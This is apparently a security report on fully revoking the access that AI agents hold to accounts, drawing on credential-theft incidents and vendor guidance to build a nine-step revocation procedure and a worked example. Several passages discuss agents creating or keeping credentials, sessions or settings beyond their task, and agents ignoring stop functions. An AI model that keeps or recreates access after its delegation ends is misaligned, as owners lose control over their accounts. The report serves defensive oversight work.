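Klue, a business software company, contained a similar theft much faster. According to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026), an intruder used a GitHub token on 11 June 2026 to collect the OAuth tokens that Klue held for its customers' Salesforce accounts. Salesforce noticed suspicious activity and alerted Klue the next day, and Klue disabled the GitHub token and replaced the OAuth credentials that morning. But somebody had obtained the GitHub token earlier, and the investigators couldn't find out how. The token may have been valid for much longer than the day or so in which it was misused.

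At METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, an intruder obtained an API key from an agent and used it for about three weeks. METR valued the model credits used at about $600,000, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*. The key gave access to a model but not to anyone's email. A spending limit would have capped the loss even if nobody had noticed the theft.

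### Stolen application secrets

The tokens at Drift and Context.ai depended on permissions that customers or their employees had granted. Intruders who have a client secret may not need a user's token. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes intruders who found client secrets in public code and used them to act as the application inside the organisation that owned it.

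The access an exposed secret gives depends on the application's permissions. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out that the application's owner has to invalidate the secret even after the file in which it appeared has been deleted.

An attack in October 2026 showed that credentials stolen from one supplier can give attackers access to many organisations. The supplier, ConnectWise, sells software to companies that manage other businesses' computers. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attack to a group it calls Storm-0940, which abused application credentials across Microsoft 365 customers. According to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*, the group tried ConnectWise's stolen credentials at more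 than 2,250 organisations. Huntress, a security company, found successful sign-ins at more than 300, but it is uncertain how many of these suffered further harm.

The same group made more than 151,000 failed attempts to guess the passwords of 327 accounts. Lockouts stopped almost 98% of the attempts, but they didn't affect the application credentials because those needed no user sign-in. ConnectWise's customers couldn't replace these credentials and could only disable or remove its applications in their own directories.

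### Credentials that a clean-up missed

Cline makes an AI coding agent that developers can install from npm, a public registry of software packages. In December 2025 the company set up an AI program to sort incoming problem reports, and a weakness in this arrangement exposed the tokens Cline uses to publish its software. A security researcher reported the weakness on 1 January 2026. Cline acted on 9 February, after the researcher had made the weakness public.

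Within half an hour, Cline had removed the AI program and begun replacing the tokens. It replaced two successfully, but staff deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active (Rizwan, 2026, *Post-mortem*). They checked the organisation's token page at npm, which showed no active tokens, but that page didn't include the exposed token.

Eight days later, somebody used the token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program, which installed an unrelated, harmless program on users' computers. Cline took about eight hours to publish a corrected version and revoke the token. StepSecurity, a security company, estimated roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. The number of people affected may be lower, since automated systems also download packages.

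An intruder got into Cloudflare's systems on 18 October 2023 with a token stolen from Okta, which handled sign-ins for Cloudflare's employees. Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, announced that month that it had identified the complete scope of the attack and contained it. But it had failed to replace one service token and three service accounts, out of thousands of credentials, because staff believed nobody used them.

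*Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, describes how an intruder began testing stolen credentials on 14 November, entered Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug database the next day, and reached its source code a week later. Cloudflare deactivated the main service account involved on 23 November and saw the intruder's last activity the following morning. It found no effect on customer data. Afterwards it replaced more than 5,000 credentials, including many it had no reason to think were stolen.

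Believing that a credential is unused is a poor reason to leave it active. If the belief is correct, revoking the credential interrupts nothing. If it's wrong, somebody may be using the credential without the owner's knowledge, in which case the owner needs to revoke it.

Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, made a similar mistake in May 2026. An attack through an open-source package exposed the company's credentials on 11 May. The company replaced all those it believed were affected but missed one, according to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026). An intruder made the first unauthorised change 60 hours after the leak, copied all of the company's code repositories and demanded a ransom, which Grafana Labs refused to pay. The company found no unauthorised access to customers' production systems.

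All three companies employed specialists and thought they had finished. Cloudflare correctly replaced well over 99% of the stolen credentials, but the intruder got in with the ones it missed. A private owner has far fewer credentials to check, but usually has no list of them and nobody to review the work.

### Credentials created by an intruder or an agent

Replacing the original four credentials would no longer have been enough at Cloudflare after 16 November, when the intruder created a user account that looked like an ordinary employee's to keep access if Cloudflare removed the service account. Cloudflare found and deactivated this account 48 minutes after it deactivated the service account. In the ConnectWise attack, Huntress saw new application secrets in one organisation's directory that would not expire until 2028.

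Microsoft (2026) describes another intruder who tried to add credentials to an application so that their access would no longer depend on the user accounts they already controlled. The attempt failed because the intruder lacked the necessary permission.

Intruders made these additions deliberately. There is very little public evidence of an agent creating or keeping a credential beyond its task without an intruder involved. Help Net Security's *The modern attack chain*, an article by a security vendor, predicts incidents in which authorised agents misuse their access, but names none.

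This lack of cases is weak evidence in either direction. A company investigates when somebody steals data or runs up a bill. If an agent leaves behind a working app password that nobody uses, there may be no alarm and no report.

### How long the access lasted

The published dates allow a rough comparison, although the periods start at different points:

| Credential | Period measured | Length |
|---|---|---|
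| Klue's GitHub token | From first known misuse to disabling | About 1 day |
| Grafana Labs' missed credential | From leak to suspension | 5 days |
| Cline's npm token | From failed replacement to revocation | 8 days |
| Drift's Salesforce tokens | From first known misuse to revocation | 12 days |
| Drift's Google mail tokens | From first known misuse to revocation | About 19 days |
| METR's API key | Period of misuse | About 3 weeks |
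| Cloudflare's main missed service account | From theft to deactivation | 36 days |
| Context.ai's token for the Vercel employee | Unknown | Unknown |

Most of these periods are far longer than the technical delays described earlier, which range from seconds to 28 hours. At Drift, shortening the life of access tokens from an hour to five minutes would have made little difference, because the intruders also had refresh tokens, which nobody revoked for days. Most of that time passed before the company knew which credential to revoke. A complete list of credentials would probably help an owner in the same position more than faster revocation would.

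### How common the problem is

Case reports can't show how often credentials outlive their purpose. The public learned of these incidents because somebody misused a credential and somebody else noticed. Nobody knows how many other old credentials still work without causing visible harm, or how many agents lost their access when they should have. The cases also come mostly from companies with security teams and a duty or commercial reason to inform customers. Private individuals are unlikely to publish a report when an old assistant can still read their mailbox.

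The companies' own accounts are limited too, because the companies wrote them while customers were deciding whether to stay and used phrases, such as "a small number", that are hard to check. Composio's 0.3% describes one intrusion at one intermediary and does not measure the risk to a typical owner.

The available survey figures come from companies that sell security products. In a contributed article for The Hacker News, Material Security, whose product monitors OAuth grants, reports that 80% of the security leaders it surveyed called unmanaged grants a critical or significant risk, 45% of organisations did nothing to monitor grants at scale, and 33% monitored them by hand. These percentages deserve little weight because the article gives no sample size and doesn't explain how the company chose the participants. It also reports that the intruders in the Drift case accessed Salesforce data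 belonging to 700 organisations, whereas Google's investigators had called those organisations potentially affected.

In a product announcement, Microsoft reports finding more than 40,000 exposed credentials across 2,500 organisations, an average of 16 each. It doesn't explain how it selected the organisations or how many of the credentials still worked, and the count isn't limited to agents. Google and Microsoft are best placed to produce a better figure, since they record each grant of access to an app and issue new tokens whenever the app uses that grant.

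## What a complete revocation procedure must cover

Cline, Cloudflare and Grafana Labs each thought they had finished replacing credentials while at least one old credential still worked. To avoid this, an owner has to decide beforehand what counts as finished.

A revocation is complete when no credential, setting or pending task that came from the delegation can lead to new access, and somebody has checked this. The definition covers the credentials the agent started with and anything it created in the account, read in a message or file, or passed to a sub-agent. It also covers indirect routes, such as an old mailbox that can reset the password for the owner's photo storage. It excludes data the agent has already copied, because revocation cannot bring it back.

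The owner may want to keep some of what the agent set up, such as a colleague's access to a shared calendar. Once the owner has reviewed that access and decided to keep it, it becomes the owner's own setting, and the revocation procedure no longer has to cover it.

Each remaining item is marked closed if good evidence shows that the service no longer accepts it, open if it still works, and unknown if the evidence is missing. The revocation is complete only when every item is closed. Zhu and Wang's three verdicts follow the same logic, although an owner's checks provide much weaker evidence than their protocol.

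### What the existing instructions cover

Microsoft and Google both publish instructions for accounts that an intruder has entered, and these make a good baseline for retiring an agent. Microsoft gives administrators six steps for a compromised mailbox:

1. Disable the account or, if that isn't possible, reset its password.
2. Revoke the user's sessions.
3. Review the devices and methods registered for multifactor authentication.
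4. Review the applications the user has approved.
5. Review the user's administrative roles.
6. Check mailbox forwarding and inbox rules.

Google's *Identify and secure compromised accounts* tells administrators to suspend the user first, which also resets the user's sign-in cookies and OAuth tokens. They then review the logs, reset the password, revoke OAuth tokens and remove app passwords. After restoring the account, they help the user check filters, forwarding and recovery details. Google gives personal account holders a longer list of settings to check and also tells them to change passwords at other sites.

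| Item | Microsoft, for administrators | Google, for administrators | Google, for personal accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the whole account | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sessions | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the device list |
| Second-step sign-in methods | Yes | No review of existing ones | Yes |
| App passwords | Yes | Yes | No |
| Approved applications | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mail forwarding and rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
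| Scheduled emails | No | No | Yes |
| Calendar sharing | No | Through the logs | No |
| File sharing | No | Through the logs | Through recent activity |
| Accounts at other services | No | Only secondary email addresses | Yes |
| The agent service's own copies | No | No | No |
| Sub-agents and their queued work | No | No | No |

The last two rows are empty because the instructions are written for intrusions, where the owner can't ask the intruder for a list of sub-agents. An agent service is usually run by a known company, which may well provide one if asked. But an agent's changes are harder to judge than an intruder's, because the owner asked for many of them.

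The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021) pays more attention to the order of the steps. It was for federal agencies that Russian intelligence had broken into, and it required them to disconnect their networks from the internet for three to five days. That would be excessive for retiring a calendar assistant, but three of its rules apply to agents as well: carry out the steps in the order given, verify each one, and report what remains undone along with the remaining risk.

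CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool* distinguishes eradication, which removes technical traces, from eviction, a coordinated effort that also prevents re-entry. A complete revocation is closer to eviction, even if the agent did nothing wrong.

### The procedure in order

CISA's Jermaine Roebuck told MeriTalk that organisations have long struggled with "the correct sequencing of actions". The steps below are ordered so that each one removes whatever could undo the next.

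#### 1. Stop the agent and save the records

The owner pauses the agent in its settings, turns off its scheduled tasks and cancels anything waiting to be sent. Otherwise the agent could recreate settings during the clean-up or start new work. Khan's tests showed that stop functions can fail, so pausing doesn't replace any of the later steps.

Before disconnecting anything, the owner should save the provider's entry for the agent, including its scopes and approval date, and the agent's own list of connected accounts, tasks and past actions, because some of this may disappear once the agent is disconnected. Administrators should also export the sign-in and audit logs. Microsoft recommends searching the audit log from just before the suspicious activity began, initially without filtering by activity type. For an agent, the search should start on the day the owner approved it. Google keeps web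 sign-ins in its log for up to six months, so the log for an agent connected a year ago no longer covers the first six months.

The people involved shouldn't plan the removal in a mailbox the agent can read. CISA's 2021 guidance bans using compromised systems for such messages, and Microsoft warns administrators not to email the user a new password.

If the owner no longer trusts the agent service, it is better to skip the records and go straight to the next step.

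#### 2. Block new tokens

An administrator disables the agent's application or identity for the whole organisation, or blocks the app in Google's admin settings. This step comes early because the waiting time in step 8 can't start while the agent can still get new tokens. The block also stops employees from approving the agent again during the clean-up.

The administrator should also check how far the approval extends. Microsoft explains that an application may have access to one user's data or to the whole organisation's, and that an administrator's approval can cover everyone. Removing the agent from one employee's account wouldn't end that wider access.

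The owner of a personal account usually has no separate block and starts with step 3.

#### 3. Remove grants and registered credentials

The owner removes every grant held by the agent service, then changes the account password and deletes any passkeys, app passwords, keys and registered devices that nobody can explain. According to Microsoft's *Detect and Remediate Illicit Consent Grants*, neither resetting passwords nor requiring multifactor authentication is effective against an outside app that already has consent.

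CISA's *Remove Malicious Enterprise Applications and Service Account Principals* (2025) favors deleting unwanted applications from a company's directory over disabling them. A deleted application can be restored for 30 days, so CISA tells administrators either to delete it permanently or to set up an alert in case it is restored. It also advises them to check who still uses an application before deleting it.

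This step also covers recovery details. If the agent can open a mailbox that could be used to reset the new password, the owner has to secure that mailbox now.

#### 4. End the sessions

Signing out everywhere feels like the natural first move, but it can fail if a registered credential still works. Suppose an agent in a browser on the company's server has added a passkey to the owner's account:

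| Time | Sessions first | Credentials first |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The owner signs out everywhere | The owner deletes the passkey |
| 10:02 | The agent signs in again with the passkey | The agent can't start a new session with it |
| 10:05 | The owner deletes the passkey | The owner signs out everywhere |
| 10:06 | The session from 10:02 is still open | No session is open |

On the left, the owner has taken both steps, but the agent still has access. The list of passkeys shows nothing suspicious, so the owner may not notice.

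The order on the right has a smaller gap, because the agent's browser is still signed in until 10:05 and could add another passkey. The owner therefore has to check the credential list again after signing out and, if a new one has appeared, delete it and sign out once more. Pausing the agent in step 1 makes a new passkey unlikely.

Disabling the account for a few minutes largely removes both gaps, because nobody can sign in between revoking sessions and reviewing sign-in methods. Microsoft's guide disables the account first, so it can safely revoke sessions second and review sign-in methods third. An administrator who leaves the account enabled because the employee needs it loses that protection and should review sign-in methods before revoking sessions.

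CISA uses the same order as the right-hand column. In its 2021 guidance, it tells agencies to remove suspicious second-factor devices and change passwords before they revoke Microsoft 365 tokens. CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025) says that, after an incident, administrators should always issue new AD FS certificates first. AD FS is a Microsoft server that some organisations use to sign in their staff. A thief with an old certificate could presumably create new sign-ins. For ordinary Microsoft 365 users, Finland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-FI) likewise recommends changing the password and then signing out everywhere.

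#### 5. Remove standing access settings

Administrators must stop the agent from signing in before they remove access settings. CISA's *Identify and Remove Suspicious Email Forwarding Rules* (2025) tells administrators to block sign-in, reset the password, revoke session tokens and record the forwarding address before they remove a rule. CISA warns that removing the rule is only a temporary setback for an intruder who still has access.

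The owner also cannot stop after step 4. MITRE ATT&CK's *Email Collection*, part of a public catalogue of intruders' methods, records that the group Star Blizzard used email forwarding rules to keep its access after victims reset their credentials.

The table earlier in the report lists most of the settings to check. For Microsoft 365, CISA adds mailbox permissions, automated workflows that could recreate a deleted rule, and mail flow rules, which administrators set for a whole organisation. Mail flow rules are worth checking if the agent ever had administrative rights. For Gmail, Google also lists the automatic reply, the address on outgoing mail, and access through the older mail protocols IMAP and POP.

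Reviewing thousands of files one by one is impractical. In Google Workspace editions that include Drive and Calendar logs, an administrator can use them to focus on changes made while the agent was connected. If it isn't clear whether anyone needs a forwarding rule, CISA recommends disabling it during the investigation and deleting it later. Removing a legitimate rule could interrupt someone's work.

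#### 6. Change the secrets the agent could read

If the owner changes an exposed password while the agent can still read the mailbox, the agent may see the new password or the link for setting it. By this stage of the procedure, the agent should no longer have access to the mailbox.

When many secrets need replacing, it helps to start with those most at risk. CISA's instructions for removing applications take this approach for Key Vault, Microsoft's store for passwords and keys. The administrator first replaces the secrets that the application is known to have retrieved, then others exposed in the same store, and finally exposed secrets elsewhere in the organisation. For a mailbox, the owner would first replace passwords in messages or files the agent is known to have opened, then search everything else within its scopes for more.

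#### 7. Revoke access at other services

Google advises owners of personal accounts to change their password on every site that shares the Google Account's password, uses the Google address for sign-in or messages, or has its password saved in the Google Account. For many people, that is nearly every account they have. Changing them all makes sense after a break-in. After an agent's ordinary retirement, the owner can start with the accounts the agent used and those that can open other accounts, then work through the results of the mailbox search.

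At each service, the owner repeats steps 3 to 5 by removing credentials, ending sessions, and checking settings. The owner also cancels bookings or orders the agent left unfinished, and asks the agent service which sub-agents received access and whether they can renew it.

#### 8. Wait out the delay

The wait starts when the last action in steps 2 to 4 has taken effect, and its length depends on the longest-lived token involved. Carrying out steps 5 to 7 can usually take up most of that time.

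The final check may have to wait longer for agents that use a Google service account. Organisations can let these agents' access tokens last up to 12 hours, and according to Google Cloud, nobody can revoke the tokens early. An administrator who deletes the key at noon might therefore have to wait until midnight to run the check.

#### 9. Verify

The final check repeats the reviews in steps 3 and 5, because an agent with a working access token could have recreated a setting after those reviews. It should rely on the provider's records instead of the agent's interface. In a company, a second person can do the final check, because whoever overlooked a credential the first time, as Cline's staff did, may overlook it again.

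The logs should show no successful requests from the agent after the calculated deadline. This is weaker evidence of revocation than a refused request, because an idle agent wouldn't make any requests either. An administrator who has a copy of the old credential can check that it is refused by trying it, ideally several times over a few minutes, because Leon's deleted Google keys still worked on some servers after others had rejected them.

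In its 2021 guidance, CISA asks agencies to keep watching for hours, days and weeks afterwards. For an agent, a second check after about 30 days is a sensible minimum. By then, a deleted Microsoft application can no longer be restored, and the longest notification subscriptions described earlier have expired.

### The running example, item by item

This example combines the earlier episodes to show the whole procedure for the owner with the assistant and the file tool. The assistant worked in a browser on the company's server, where the owner had once signed in to Google. It also used an old mailbox and accounts at a shop and a travel site.

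| Item | Action | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email scheduled in Gmail | Cancel it | The "Scheduled" list is empty | Closed |
| Assistant's grant | Remove it from the linked apps | No entry, even after the wait | Closed |
| File tool's grant | Remove it from the linked apps | No entry, even after the wait | Closed |
| Unfamiliar passkey from April | Delete it | Only the owner's passkeys remain after the sign-out | Closed |
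| App password for an unknown program | Delete it | The App Passwords page is empty | Closed |
| Google session on the company's server | Change the password and sign out that device | The list shows only the owner's devices | Closed |
| Folder shared with an outside address | Remove the person | The "Share" window lists only the owner | Closed |
| Secret calendar address in an old email | Reset it | The old address no longer opens the calendar | Closed |
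| Old mailbox | Change the password, sign out everywhere, check forwarding and recovery details | Recent activity comes only from the owner | Closed |
| Photo storage | Change the password and sign out everywhere | The device list shows only the owner's phone | Closed |
| Shop | Change the password | The shop doesn't show open sessions | Unknown |
| Travel site | Change the password | The device list still shows the session from April | Open |
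| Hotel room on hold | Ask the hotel to cancel | The hotel confirms the cancellation | Closed |
| Sub-agents for documents and translation | Ask the company to end their access | The company confirms for its own agent, but the translator's operator doesn't reply | Unknown |

Eleven of the fourteen items are closed, one is open and two are unknown. The revocation isn't complete, but the owner knows which three items are left and can act on them.

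The travel site comes first because the owner knows that session still works. If the site has no button for ending it, the owner can ask customer support to end it, or close the account. Changing the shop password may or may not have ended the assistant's session there, but the owner can remove the saved payment card so that an open session could do less harm.

The translator is the hardest case because removing the assistant's grant may have ended its access, but the owner can't confirm this. The owner can set a date to ask again and check the account for new activity until then. If nobody ever answers, the result stays unknown, and a month without activity isn't enough to mark it closed.

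If the owner had only removed the two grants and changed the password, that would have left the shared folder, the passkey, the secret address and the access to other accounts in place.

### Why not disable the whole account?

An administrator could reasonably object that nine steps are too many when one click disables the account. Disabling it stops new sign-ins at once and doesn't require anyone to know which credentials exist. Microsoft strongly recommends disabling a compromised account until the investigation is over.

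If a person also uses the account, locking them out of their mail for a day may harm the company more than the agent's leftover access would. The owner of a personal account could only delete it, and would then lose the address where other services send password resets.

Disabling the account also leaves gaps:

- Other applications may keep their own sessions. Microsoft recommends removing the user from each application as well, including those where someone has to do it by hand.
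- An OAuth application can have access that doesn't depend on the user. Microsoft has observed intruders who used such applications to keep their access after losing the account they had first broken into.
- A public link to a file still opens the file, and an outsider with access to a shared folder can still read it.
- In organisations that copy accounts from their own servers to Microsoft's cloud, the synchronisation program may enable the account again, according to the security company Pen Test Partners. The administrator has to check later that the account is still disabled.
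- When the administrator restores the account, any passkey, forwarding rule or grant that nobody removed comes back into use.

Google's suspension does more than Microsoft's first step because it resets OAuth tokens as well as cookies. But Google doesn't treat suspension as sufficient, since it tells administrators to revoke the tokens and remove app passwords before they restore the user.

Disabling the account works best as a short part of the procedure. An administrator can disable it at the start of step 2, remove the credentials and sessions, and re-enable it for the employee half an hour later. If the account belongs to one agent and no person uses it, it can stay disabled. In that case the objection is mostly right, although the shared links and the accounts at other services still need attention.

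### What revocation cannot undo

A message the assistant sent in April stays in the recipient's mailbox. If it contained an error or a harmful link, the owner can only send a follow-up. NCSC-FI publishes a model warning for people who received phishing messages from a compromised account, which names the sender and subject line and tells recipients what to do if they clicked the link and entered their password. The owner can send a similar notice if an agent sent confidential figures to the wrong client, using the records from step 1 to identify who received what.

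Copies are harder to trace. The owner can ask the agent service to delete what it has stored, but a written confirmation doesn't prove that no backup remains. People who opened a shared folder may have downloaded its contents. If the copied material includes other people's personal data, the owner may also have to notify a data protection authority.

Files on a laptop or phone can remain readable after the user has lost access to the account. Microsoft's device management can erase company data from a device, but only when the device connects to the internet. If a laptop is switched off, a desktop agent's files will stay on it until somebody turns it on and it connects.

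The owner should list these losses separately. Otherwise, an owner who can't retrieve the copied mail may also give up on deleting the passkey, which takes only a minute.

### Preparing before the agent starts

Most of the effort in the nine steps goes into finding what to revoke. tianpan.co's *Credentials Residue* (2026), a blog post about retiring agents, describes how an agent gathers resources while it runs: a search index the first time it needs one, a connection to a new MCP server, and a copy of real conversations that a developer saved for testing. Deleting the agent's code leaves these resources in place. According to the post, teams skip the rest of the cleanup because they have no list of what to revoke.

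#### A separate identity for each agent

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends giving every agent its own identity and keys. In the worked example, the assistant's grant, the passkey, the app password, the Google session and the scheduled email would then have belonged to the assistant's account, and closing that account would have dealt with these five of the fourteen items together. The owner would only have had to move any outside accounts registered to the assistant's address first, and stop sharing folders and calendars with it.

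Separate identities also let an administrator see in the logs whether the agent or the employee shared a folder.

#### An inventory from the first day

The owner can begin the list when approving the agent and add to it whenever the agent gains access. A spreadsheet is enough for one person. Useful columns are:

- the agent, the company behind it, and the name under which the provider lists it
- the date of approval, the scopes and the planned end date
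- where the tokens are stored, if the agent service says
- settings the agent has created, such as shares and filters
- accounts the agent has opened or used at other services
- sub-agents, and who runs them
- the page where the owner can remove each item.

A company needs something stricter. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that administrators keep a registry of approved agents and regularly compare it with the agents actually running. Any agent or key not in the registry would be denied access, so a forgotten credential would not work. The Centre also recommends that agents be unable to alter the logs, since a log that the agent can edit is of little use in step 1 or step 9.

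For applications that don't remove users automatically, Microsoft suggests a system that opens a ticket when an employee loses access, so that somebody removes the account by hand. A company could open the same kind of ticket on the day it retires an agent.

#### Narrow scopes and end dates

Each scope the owner refuses to grant leaves less to search during revocation. If the assistant had never had access to all the owner's files, the owner wouldn't need to look through them for old passwords.

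Expiry dates end a credential's access even if everyone forgets to revoke it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises replacing permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete. It also advises giving delegations to sub-agents an explicit expiry time and recording the chain of grants. Where a provider doesn't offer expiry dates, a calendar reminder is a poor but workable substitute, provided it goes to a person and not to the agent.

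#### Rehearsal

An owner can test the procedure on an agent that has only had access to a trial account. The agent shares a file, schedules an email and opens an account at another service, and then someone who didn't set it up tries to revoke everything using only the inventory. The owner can compare what was revoked with what the agent did to find items the inventory missed, and measure how long the agent's requests keep succeeding after revocation to find the delay for that product.

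CISA's planning tool can generate plans for such exercises, though it is meant for intrusions and would need extra steps for sub-agents and queued work. The most valuable result is the list of items that remain unknown. The owner can ask the agent service about them before connecting the real mailbox, while the company still has a reason to answer in order to win the sale.
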